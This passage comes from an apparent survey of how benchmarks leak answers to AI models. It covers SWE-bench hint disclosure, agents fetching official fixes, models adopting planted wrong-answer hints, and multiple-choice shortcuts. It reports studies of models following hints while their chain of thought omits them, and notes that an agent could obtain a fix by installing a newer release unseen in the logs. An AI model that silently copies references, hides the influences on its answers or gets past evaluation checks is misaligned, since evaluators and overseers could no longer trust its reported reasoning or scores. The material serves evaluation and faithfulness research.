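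Each figure comes from a single run per task, so it depends partly on luck. The paper gives an indication of how much, because it reports two sets of results without hints for a larger group of 131 Pro tasks. The prompts should have been identical, yet GPT 5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, solved 77 tasks in one set and 85 in the other, a difference of 6 percentage points.

### When more disclosure did not help

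The paper also gave hints to GPT 5.6 Luna and MiniMax M2.5. All the figures below use the layout in which DeepSeek scored 27.9%.

| Hint, 68 Pro tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT 5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 2.9% | 55.9% |
| Names | 22.1% | 10.3% | 54.4% |
| Declarations | 29.4% | 14.7% | 73.5% |
| Declarations and a one-sentence description | 16.2% | 16.2% | 66.2% |
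| Declarations and both descriptions | 27.9% | 23.5% | 57.4% |

GPT 5.6 Luna did best with declarations alone, solving 50 tasks, compared with 39 with the full descriptions, which was about the same as with no hint. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and the paper makes dozens of such comparisons. So the descriptions may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that they helped, even though they came from the official patch.

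It is also odd that bare names had no effect on GPT 5.6 Luna. The tests can't pass without the right names, so a model that had been failing for lack of them should have improved. Luna may already have been guessing many of the names from the project's naming conventions or recalling them from memory, or it may have needed the signature and location as well.

Disclosing more identifiers mostly helped the weaker models. On the 131 tasks, the DefUse rule selected an average of 1.2 identifiers per task, and a broad rule modelled on SWE-bench Pro's selected 17.2. With declarations for the larger set, GPT 5.6 Luna scored 72.5% instead of 69.5%, DeepSeek scored 22.1% instead of 13.0%, and MiniMax scored 22.1% instead of 15.3%. By the logic of the DefUse rule, the agent could have named the additional identifiers differently without failing a test. But they show how the official solution divides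 up the work, which seems to have helped DeepSeek and MiniMax.

The pattern did not hold on other benchmarks. On 40 tasks from FEA-Bench, a collection of feature requests, DeepSeek solved 16 with the narrow selection and 14 with the broad one, while GPT 5.6 Luna solved 30 with the narrow selection and 32 with the broad one. Differences of two tasks are weak evidence, but these results don't suggest that a broad selection always raises scores.

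### Rating hints for necessity and disclosure

Since scores can't separate specification from solution, *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* also had GPT 5.6 Luna read the hints and rate each part from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- *Necessity* is how hard the information would be to obtain without the official patch. It is 0 if the report states it and 3 if the author of the patch chose it freely.
- *Disclosure* is how much of the solution it contains. It is 0 for what something is called, where it is and how to call it, and 3 for a near transcription of the code.
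- *Guidance* is how far it directs the agent's actions, from 0 for a plain fact to 3 for an instruction that could replace a plan.

The ratings cover 160 identifiers from the same 68 tasks.

| Part of the hint | Necessity | Disclosure | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 2.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Name | 1.88 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| File path | 1.19 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Short description | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
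| Long description | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.68 |

The paper combines the three ratings into a margin, which is necessity minus the larger of the other two. Signatures have the largest margin (2.45), followed by names (1.76). The margins for both descriptions are indistinguishable from zero, and the paper concludes that hints should go no further than declarations.

The zeros for disclosure mean less than they seem to, because the scale assigns 0 to anything that says how to call a function. The signature in the Ansible task, for instance, reveals that the caller may supply a list of preferences, which an agent would otherwise have had to think of. If the benchmark is meant to test design, that detail gives away part of the solution.

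The margin is also the same for a useless sentence that reveals nothing (0 − 0 = 0) and an indispensable one that reveals the whole solution (3 − 3 = 0). The long descriptions are closer to the second kind. They may make some tasks trivial, but removing them may make those tasks impossible. It is better to rewrite them to state the behaviour the tests check and omit the method, or to change the tests to accept any correct solution. OpenAI favours new benchmarks written for the purpose by experienced developers, because tests from real projects were meant to check only one particular change.

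GPT 5.6 Luna's ratings of the descriptions were also inconsistent. It rated every item three times, and all three ratings agreed for 94% of the signatures but only 41% to 42% of the descriptions. It sometimes made simple factual errors about names. The researchers checked whether 31 identifiers already existed in the project's code. The model answered correctly for 18 without the search results and for all 31 with them.

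File paths are a borderline case because they contain none of the solution's code but save the agent a search. How much they help depends on what else the agent knows. Bruno and colleagues found that location had no significant effect when the report still suggested a fix. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), where agents have to discover bugs for themselves, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 scored 2.9%. When the prompt listed the lines that the official fixes had changed, it scored 19.2%, roughly twice its score with file names alone. Finding the bug is most of the task in that benchmark, so a line number counts as solution information there. The instructions for GPT 5.6 Luna's ratings likewise class a range of lines as high in disclosure, though with no guidance.

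### Fixes found while the agent works

Even when the bug report is redacted, an agent can find the reference solution outside its prompt. A code repository normally stores every earlier version of the code. If the agent's copy also includes versions from after the fix, the agent can display the official patch with one command. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the fix is also on the web.

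Bruno and colleagues checked for this in all 8,649 of their runs. Their agents had a snapshot of the code without its history, but they also had internet access, which the standard set-up allows so that they can install software. The researchers searched the logs for commands that fetch remote content, such as curl or git clone, and found them in 55 runs (0.6%), mostly in attempts to reproduce the bug. Only one run opened a page linked in the bug report, and the same model solved that task in all its other runs without opening the page.

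Looking up fixes therefore contributed next to nothing to their results. This may not hold for other agents, especially ones that have a search tool or can see the project's history. A search for particular commands can also miss an agent that gets the official fix by installing a newer release of the project it is supposed to repair, because the log shows only an ordinary installation. Evaluators can prevent this by installing everything the task needs in advance and then cutting off the network.

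Whether such a lookup is cheating depends on what the result is used to claim. A developer who finds that a later release already fixes the bug has done the job well, and an agent that does the same is useful. But its success is no evidence that it could repair a bug nobody has fixed yet.

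## Suggested answers: right and wrong hints in question prompts

Copying is easier to detect in multiple-choice questions than in code or translations. The answer is a single letter, so a prompt that suggests a letter contains a complete reference. If that letter is wrong, the entire reference is corrupted, and a model can't correct the planted error while copying the rest. An agent that reads a suggested fix, by contrast, may write a patch that mixes copied and original lines.

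### One question, three prompts

The evaluator asks each question without a hint, with a hint that names the correct answer, and with a hint that names a wrong one. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right without a hint. Model A uses a hint only when it can't work out the answer. Model B always gives the suggested answer.

| | No hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 100% | 90% |
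| Model B | 90% | 100% | 0% |

A model that copies a correct hint gives the same letter as one that solves the question. With correct hints, the reference gap is therefore 10 points for both models, although A copied 10 answers and B copied 100, and only the wrong hint can distinguish them.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, ran this experiment on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models, with 5,000 exam questions in English and four Indian languages. The models answered with a letter and no written reasoning. For each question, the researchers picked one wrong option at random and used it in every wrong hint for that question.

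| Sentence added to the prompt | Correct answers | Chose the suggested option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | – |
| An irrelevant remark | 49.9% | – |
| An expert chose the right answer | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Most people chose the right answer | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| An expert chose a wrong answer | 30.0% | 52.4% |
| Most people chose a wrong answer | 44.6% | 25.6% |

(The first row counts unreadable replies as wrong, and the others leave them out.)

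When the models had been right without a hint, they switched to the expert's wrong option 41.1% of the time. Together with the table, this implies that they chose it on roughly 63% of the questions they had missed without a hint. When the expert was right, they gave the expert's answer on roughly 70% of the questions they had missed, assuming they kept the answers they already had right. So they followed a wrong expert almost as often as a right one on questions they couldn't answer alone.

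*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) calls this pattern "blind switching". It tested models that had first declined to answer and then received a suggestion. Three Qwen 3 models accepted right and wrong suggestions at similar rates, 45% to 50%. On medical exam questions, GPT-5.2 accepted about 90% of the right suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones.

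### Calculating the adoption rate

The adoption rate excludes wrong answers that the model would have given without the hint. If a wrong answer, C, appears in 4% of replies without a hint and in 34% when the prompt suggests it, the adoption rate is 30 percentage points. With 100 replies in each condition, the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical questions with right and wrong hints, uses two simpler measures without the subtraction: the "flip rate", the share of answers that differ from the unhinted ones, and "hint adherence", the share that match the hint. The flip rate includes changes to options the hint did not suggest, and hint adherence includes answers the model would have chosen without the hint.

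Models also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that randomness and small changes to the prompt made models switch about 1% to 5% of the time, compared with 10% to 30% for most of their hints. Counting only questions that the model first got right doesn't solve this, because none of those first answers is C, but some second answers would be C even without a hint. The evaluator therefore has to ask again without the hint, or with an irrelevant sentence in its place, and subtract the share of replies that switch to C from the share that switch to C with the hint.

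Ravikiran and Vohra ran such a control but don't report how often models switched to the planted option. Because they chose that option at random, we can estimate the rate. If a model changes 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones when asked again, and each question has nine wrong options, about 1% of the correct answers will change to the planted one. That hardly affects the 41.1% for the expert, but it could explain why Claude switched 1.3% of the time when the hint came from "another AI assistant".

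### From Turpin's experiment to Anthropic's six hints

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues used hints to study whether a model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before its answer) reveals what influenced the answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models hints towards a particular answer, such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to earlier examples. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested option, but their reasoning didn't mention the hints.

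Chua and Evans give an example from their version of the test. When they asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, a model correctly chose the Mississippian. They then added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was the Hohokam. In one reply, the model reasoned that the Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it only stated that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds.

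Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues, applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. It used questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026), a replication by an automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, lists the six kinds of hint:

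- a person's opinion, from the user or a Stanford professor
- an earlier reply, written by the researchers but presented as the model's own, that gives the answer
- a black square beside the correct option in ten examples, and beside the suggested option in the real question
- a block of data about the question that includes an answer
- a piece of grading code that accepts only one letter
- a message telling the model that it has gained unauthorized access to the system and stating the answer.

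The researchers counted a question only if the model's answer without the hint differed from the suggested one. If the model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, they inferred that it had used the hint. They corrected the totals for switches that would happen by chance. Another model checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

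### Do newer models still follow hints?

Anthropic stated in 2025, in the system cards it publishes with its models, that newer Claude models rarely used such hints and that the test was no longer informative. The Redwood replication contradicts this. All thirty models tested, including ten Claude models, sometimes switched to a wrong answer that a hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a user's wrong opinion, but it followed the black square on 24% of eligible questions and the grading code even more often. The newest GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash models followed wrong hints most often.

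The models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones, but this does not by itself show good judgment, because the two rates come from different questions. The correct hints always differed from the model's own answer, so they appeared only on questions the model had missed.

A model may also get such a question right on a second attempt. When the researchers asked again without a hint, Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer about 15% of the time and Opus 4.1 around 31%. Anthropic's correction for chance doesn't fully remove these cases, because it assumes that random changes are spread evenly over the options, when second attempts favor the right one. Wrong hints avoid this problem because a model that finds the right answer on its own won't match the hint.

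Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using more explicit versions of the six hints, all of which pointed to wrong answers. Averaged over the hints, the share of answers that switched to the suggested option ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. These rates would be somewhat lower if he had subtracted random changes.

The main unexplained disagreement is over DeepSeek-R1, which followed wrong hints far less often in the Redwood replication than in Anthropic's study. Running the model through a second provider gave the same result, so a faulty copy of the model is a less likely cause.

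### Authority, wording and difficulty

The next table shows how often each model in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment switched from a correct answer to the planted one, depending on who had supposedly chosen it. In the last three columns, the prompt described the source only by how often it is correct.

| Model | Another AI | Most people | A student | An expert | 20% correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
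|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 37.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.1% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 66.0% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 17.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 20.4% | 34.7% | 37.0% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The expert had the most influence on every model. The other sources don't rank consistently, and their wording differed, since the student "guessed" while the others "chose". GPT-5.4's rates of about 7% for four quite different sources are too high to be explained by random changes. They suggest that merely naming an option shifts some answers to it, whoever is said to have chosen it.

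*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found a similar effect of authority in GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. A user's own opinion influenced the models more than a neutral third party's but much less than a credible source's. An answer returned by a lookup tool was particularly influential, and most models were influenced almost as much when a user merely reported the tool's answer.

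Small changes in wording also affect how often models give in. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared challenges such as "Are you sure?" with versions that also named a wrong answer, and every model gave in more often when the challenge named one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that earlier research found models respond quite differently to a suggestion phrased as a question than to one phrased as an assertion. An adoption rate measured with a single sentence may therefore depend as much on the sentence as on the model, so evaluators should average over several phrasings.

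Models also follow wrong hints more often on hard questions. On English questions in Ravikiran and Vohra's study, models switched to the planted answer 6.6% of the time when the other three models had all answered correctly, and 27.8% of the time when none of the others had (95% confidence interval 13.9% to 41.7%, based on few cases). The Redwood replication likewise found more switching on GPQA than on the easier MMLU for almost every model. Some correct answers to hard questions are lucky guesses, which a wrong hint can change more easily.

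The choice of wrong answer probably matters too. Shapira and colleagues planted the wrong option that another model selected as most plausible, which is likely to attract more answers than a random wrong option. Adoption rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

### When it makes sense to follow a suggestion

A person who is unsure of an answer should usually listen to an expert, and the same goes for a model. Bayes' rule shows when the suggestion should win. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer, A, an 80% chance of being right. It divides the other 20% evenly, so each remaining option has a 2.2% chance. A source that is right with probability *r* now suggests option X. If the source makes its mistakes at random, it had a one-in-nine chance of landing on X whenever it was wrong. The two answers should then be weighed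 as follows:

weight of X = 0.022 × *r*

weight of A = 0.80 × (1 − *r*) ÷ 9

Dividing by the total for all ten options gives the new probabilities:

| How often the source is right | X is right | A is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 78% |
| 50% | 17% | 68% |
| 90% | 65% | 29% |

The model should switch to the source's answer only if the source is more reliable than the model's own answer, which here means right more than 80% of the time. Of the four models, Gemma came closest to this pattern. It rarely followed a source that was right 20% of the time and usually followed one that was right 90% of the time. Qwen followed both about equally, so it wasn't taking reliability into account. GPT-5.4 mostly kept its own answer even against the 90% source, which makes sense only if it was very confident in that answer.

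Ravikiran and Vohra don't know how confident the models were, so they don't call any of these rates too high. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a framework for making that judgment by comparing how far a model's beliefs move with how far they should move under Bayes' rule.

A model with a low adoption rate may just be resisting suggestions of any kind. Shapira and colleagues mixed right and wrong suggestions, and Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, Opus 5's rate rose to only 27% and Sonnet 5's rose to 98%. System prompts that discouraged deference to users also made the models less likely to accept credible corrections.

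The two behaviors also seem to depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that supported giving in to users. The models then gave in less, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore recommends testing a model both with unsupported pressure and with real evidence for the right answer.

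Copying a suggested answer may be reasonable, but it is no evidence of the skill a benchmark is meant to measure. The same is true when a coding agent looks up an existing fix. We can therefore use the adoption rate, the share of cases in which a model takes the suggested answer, without deciding when models should follow suggestions.

### Can stated reasoning replace the ablation?

Reading a model's reasoning would be less work than running every question again. It could also show whether a hint influenced an individual answer, while an adoption rate describes only a whole set. But models often use hints without mentioning them, at rates that depend on the model and the hint. In Young's study, the share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints presented as stolen answer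 keys 79.4% of the time, but those presented as their own earlier answers only 35.5% of the time.

These rates also depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young assessed the same 10,276 answers in two ways. The overall rate was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 82.6% with a combination of keyword matching and three other models. For the professor's opinion, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. Published rates for DeepSeek-R1 include Anthropic's 39%, Chua and Evans's 59% (for the professor hint alone) and Young's 74.8%. The Redwood replication got a rate close to Anthropic's with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, but a far higher one when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same text.

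Correct hints are the ones that raise benchmark scores, and all thirty models in the Redwood replication acknowledged them less often in their reasoning than wrong hints, by a median of 34 points. Some of these models may have solved the problem themselves on the second try and had no hint use to acknowledge. After the researchers removed every question that a model ever got right without the hint, the median difference was still 19 points. Acknowledgment rates for wrong hints therefore probably overstate how often a model would acknowledge using a correct reference.

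Users may not be able to see the part of the reasoning that mentions the hint. Several companies now show only a summary of their models' reasoning, and final answers often omit the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested referred to the hint in their private reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

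A reply can leave out a hint without its reasoning being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any written explanation leaves things out. When they sampled 16 replies per question from a small Gemma model, at least one acknowledged the professor's opinion in nearly 90% of cases. With two small Llama models, the figure stayed below half. Extra samples hardly helped when the hints were black squares or data blocks. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* suggests that models omit the hint because mentioning it may not help them reach the answer. These are good objections to calling such reasoning dishonest, but they also confirm that a model may have used the reference even if a single reply doesn't mention it.

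A model judging transcripts can also wrongly count an answer as relying on the hint. In one transcript from the Redwood replication, DeepSeek-R1 worked through a contract-law question, reached the right answer, and then noted that the data block contained the same answer. Claude 3 Opus counted this as relying on the hint, while Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

The best evidence that reading a model's reasoning can reveal whether it used a clue comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. OpenAI's o3 then judged from the reasoning, without seeing the clue, whether the model had used one. It correctly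 classified 99.3% of the answers that relied on a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on simple clues that the reasoning often failed to mention, presumably because the work shown didn't lead to the answer.

The detector would probably do worse on questions that a model can nearly solve, because a copied answer may come with a plausible derivation. Even with METR's low error rates, many flags are false alarms when copying is rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers rely on a reference, the detector would flag about 50 of them correctly and 36 of the others by mistake. To check a flagged answer, the evaluator can ask the same question several times without the reference and see whether the model still reaches that answer.

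## Answer options: multiple-choice tests

Even without a hint, a multiple-choice prompt contains the correct answer, along with several wrong ones called *distractors*. A model can choose correctly by recognizing the right answer or ruling out the wrong ones, even if it couldn't have produced the answer itself. The options therefore serve as a reference, although the model can't simply copy the correct one because nothing marks it. A high score is stronger evidence that a model can pick the answer from a list than that it can answer the question without one.

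### The guessing floor

If a question has k options, a script that picks one at random is right 1/k of the time, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. This guessing floor is the multiple-choice counterpart of the copy-only score. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

The correction assumes that a model either can identify the correct answer or picks at random among all the options. Suppose a model can identify the correct answer to 60 of 100 four-option questions and can rule out two wrong options on each of the other 40. It will get about half of those 40 right and score about 80%. The corrected score is about 73%, still 13 points above the 60% of questions for which it can identify the answer.

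The score expected from guessing also rises quickly with the number of attempts when researchers count a question as solved if any attempt is right. With four options, at least one of ten random guesses is right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and trying each option once always succeeds. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) therefore converts four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, to open-ended questions.

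### How options give away answers

Sometimes the correct option looks different from the rest. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands under certain conditions. Nine options are values with units, such as 3.2 J/K, and the correct one is 0 without a unit.

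A model can also check the options instead of deriving an answer. Solving x³ − 4x = 15 takes some algebra, but if the options are 1, 2, 3 and 5, trying each one quickly shows that 3 works. Or the model can calculate an answer and choose the nearest option, which turns some slightly wrong calculations into correct answers. Choosing the nearest option doesn't always help; on the entropy question, Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone, 2.88 J/K, and picked 3.2.

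Finally, the options may reveal the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave the model Mixtral four options without the question: a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core. Mixtral guessed that the question was which item was most likely to be biodegradable, and chose the apple core. The real question was which would decay fastest.

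### Removing the question

That example comes from an experiment that removed the questions from three benchmarks and kept the answer options. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The researchers tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2, giving each some solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly higher than it would be from always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

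They then tested three explanations:

- *Memory.* They kept the question but left the options blank, removed them, or replaced all four with the correct answer. Only a model that remembered the right letter could do well, and none did much better than the script.
- *Cues within single options.* They had the models judge each option alone as true or false. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than seeing all four, so the models must have gained something from comparing them.
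- *Guessing the question.* They had Llama write a question to fit the options and then answer it. In 43 ARC cases where it chose the correct option and its question was answerable, 42% of its questions matched the original in meaning. When it chose a wrong option, none did.

Newer models can still answer many questions from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. All scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy in only 15 of 36 cases without the question, compared with 25 of 36 with it. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning did about as well from the options alone as from the full question.

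Chandak and colleagues looked for the cues directly by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then testing it on new items. The last column of the table shows the results after the correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on options only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
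| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Random guessing scores lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but MMLU-Pro's options reveal more about which answer is correct. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors, and a trained model can apparently often distinguish them from the correct answers. HellaSwag has a similar weakness, because people wrote its correct answers and a model wrote its distractors.

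### Why these results don't prove that models cheat

Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark and 50% when it sees only the answer options. It may still know the answer to every question it can solve from the options alone. In that case, better distractors would leave its score at 90%. The options-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the model uses it when it can read the question.

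Some of the models' success when they answer without seeing the question also depends on real knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 samples of the models' written reasoning on ARC. When a model guessed the question and then chose the correct option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. With the full question, the models still sometimes mentioned superficial cues, but usually as a check after they had solved the problem. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer, as the experiments with hints showed.

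Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, therefore count a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options without inferring the question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this lowers the share of questions with a shortcut from 83% to 6%. The 6% may be too low, because a model that saw a question in training could reconstruct it from memory, and the researchers found 47% of TruthfulQA online. But dropping the questions with shortcuts from 12 benchmarks didn't change the ranking of ten models.

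### Removing the options

A more direct way to find out what the options contribute is to ask the question without them. Chandak and colleagues had models write free-form answers, then had a second model check whether each answer matched the correct option.

They first tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program's verdicts on the model's free-form answers, measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

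| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Model picks from all the options | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Evaluator picks the option the model finds most probable | 0.07 |
| Free answer, matched by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Free answer, matched by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

This comparison favors matching, because the matching model and the program grade the same text, while the other methods need a new response from the tested model. Random differences between two responses would lower agreement even if the options gave no help. But they would produce disagreements in both directions, and 85% of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice were problems that the tested model got right only with the options.

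No program can grade the answers for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses on each benchmark. They also discarded questions that made no sense without the options or had several right answers, which left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. This filtering matters because the options can specify what kind of answer is expected, such as how detailed it should be.

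On the GPQA-Diamond questions, removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20% across models, and the best model scored 60%. The rankings of 17 models also changed. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Only some of these changes were statistically significant. With 126 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±9 points.

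Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, ran a larger comparison, with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They calculated how much the options helped beyond random guessing:

exploitation = score with options − (free score + (1 − free score) ÷ k)

The part in brackets is the score a model would get by answering what it could and guessing the rest. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 77.3% without options, and guessing among four options on the remaining questions would raise that to 83%. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. Among models with more than about 50 billion parameters, options raised scores by 30 to 40 points before adjusting for guessing. Choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded with the options and failed without them.

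Some of that gap may come from strict grading, since a program had to recognize each free answer as equivalent to the correct one. Raman and colleagues therefore had models reason without the options, then see them and immediately pick a letter. They counted a question as correct if either the free answer or the letter was right. All but one of the models in this comparison still did better when they could reason about the options from the start, even after the researchers subtracted what each model could score from the options alone. So the options help models that can also read the question, which the options-only tests could not show.

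### Is multiple choice cheap and exact?

The main defense of multiple-choice tests is practical. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) describe them as deterministic, comparable across model sizes and requiring little compute. An evaluator can test a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions just by measuring the probability it assigns to each option, without having it generate any text.

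But that score also depends on how the options are worded. Janeiro and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models, one on English text and one on a Spanish translation of it. On ARC's easier questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3%, each in its own language. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Rewording only the correct option raised the English model's accuracy by about 8 points. The researchers recommend writing several versions of every option and using the most probable version of each. This reduced the gap between the models to less than a point.

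Chat models usually write out a choice, and a program then has to find it in the text. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues tested this step with 36 models in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026). On multiple-choice benchmarks, the program's errors lowered Qwen3 32B's measured accuracy by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places. Almost all the loss came from answers that the program found but failed to match to the correct option. A small model trained to do the matching graded 98.5% of MMLU answers correctly, compared with 88.1% for the program, and took about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

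Free-form answers need not cost more to evaluate either. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer responses when they had options, often solving the problem first and then discussing each option. The savings from shorter free-form responses exceeded the cost of most of the matching models they tried, though a matching model can introduce errors of its own. Multiple choice is still cheaper for models in training, because measuring the probability of a few options is much faster than generating an answer.

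### Choosing as a real task

Some real tasks consist of choosing, as when a doctor weighs several possible diagnoses or an agent selects a tool. The options belong in the prompt for these tasks. But such tasks are a small share of what people ask chatbots to do. Raman and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice.

A real list of options may also lack a correct answer. Raman and colleagues tested this case by replacing one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. In one question out of k, the option they replaced was the correct one. When the correct answer was missing, DeepSeek R1 (70B) recognized this only 58% of the time. An ordinary multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do when every option is wrong.

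Multiple choice may still be good enough for ranking models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the ability of 189 models from 14 multiple-choice benchmarks, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with ratings based on human preferences. The method also uses which wrong options a model picks, so plain accuracy may correlate less closely with those ratings. The correlation can also be high across models of very different ability even if the order of similar models is unreliable, so the changes in ranking found by Chandak and colleagues matter when comparing similar models.

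### Harder options and more of them

Adding distractors lowers the score a model can get by guessing, but it can introduce faults. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found that 17% of MMLU-Pro questions have implausible distractors, compared with 7% in MMLU, and 22% have more than one correct answer, compared with 10%. In one question, the correct answer is "zero" and a model-written distractor is "does not change", which means the same. Some of the drop in scores from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is therefore due to bad questions. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors written by different models resemble one another but generally differ from those written by people, which may help explain how a trained model can spot them.

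Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, went much further. Their models had to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among 4 to 100 sentences. They used the same 30 incorrect sentences throughout, with 1,000 random sets of correct ones for each. These are the scores on the harder version, corrected for guessing:

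| Model | 4 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 71% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 90% | 20% |
| A.X 4.0 | 85% | 56% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 75% | 13% |

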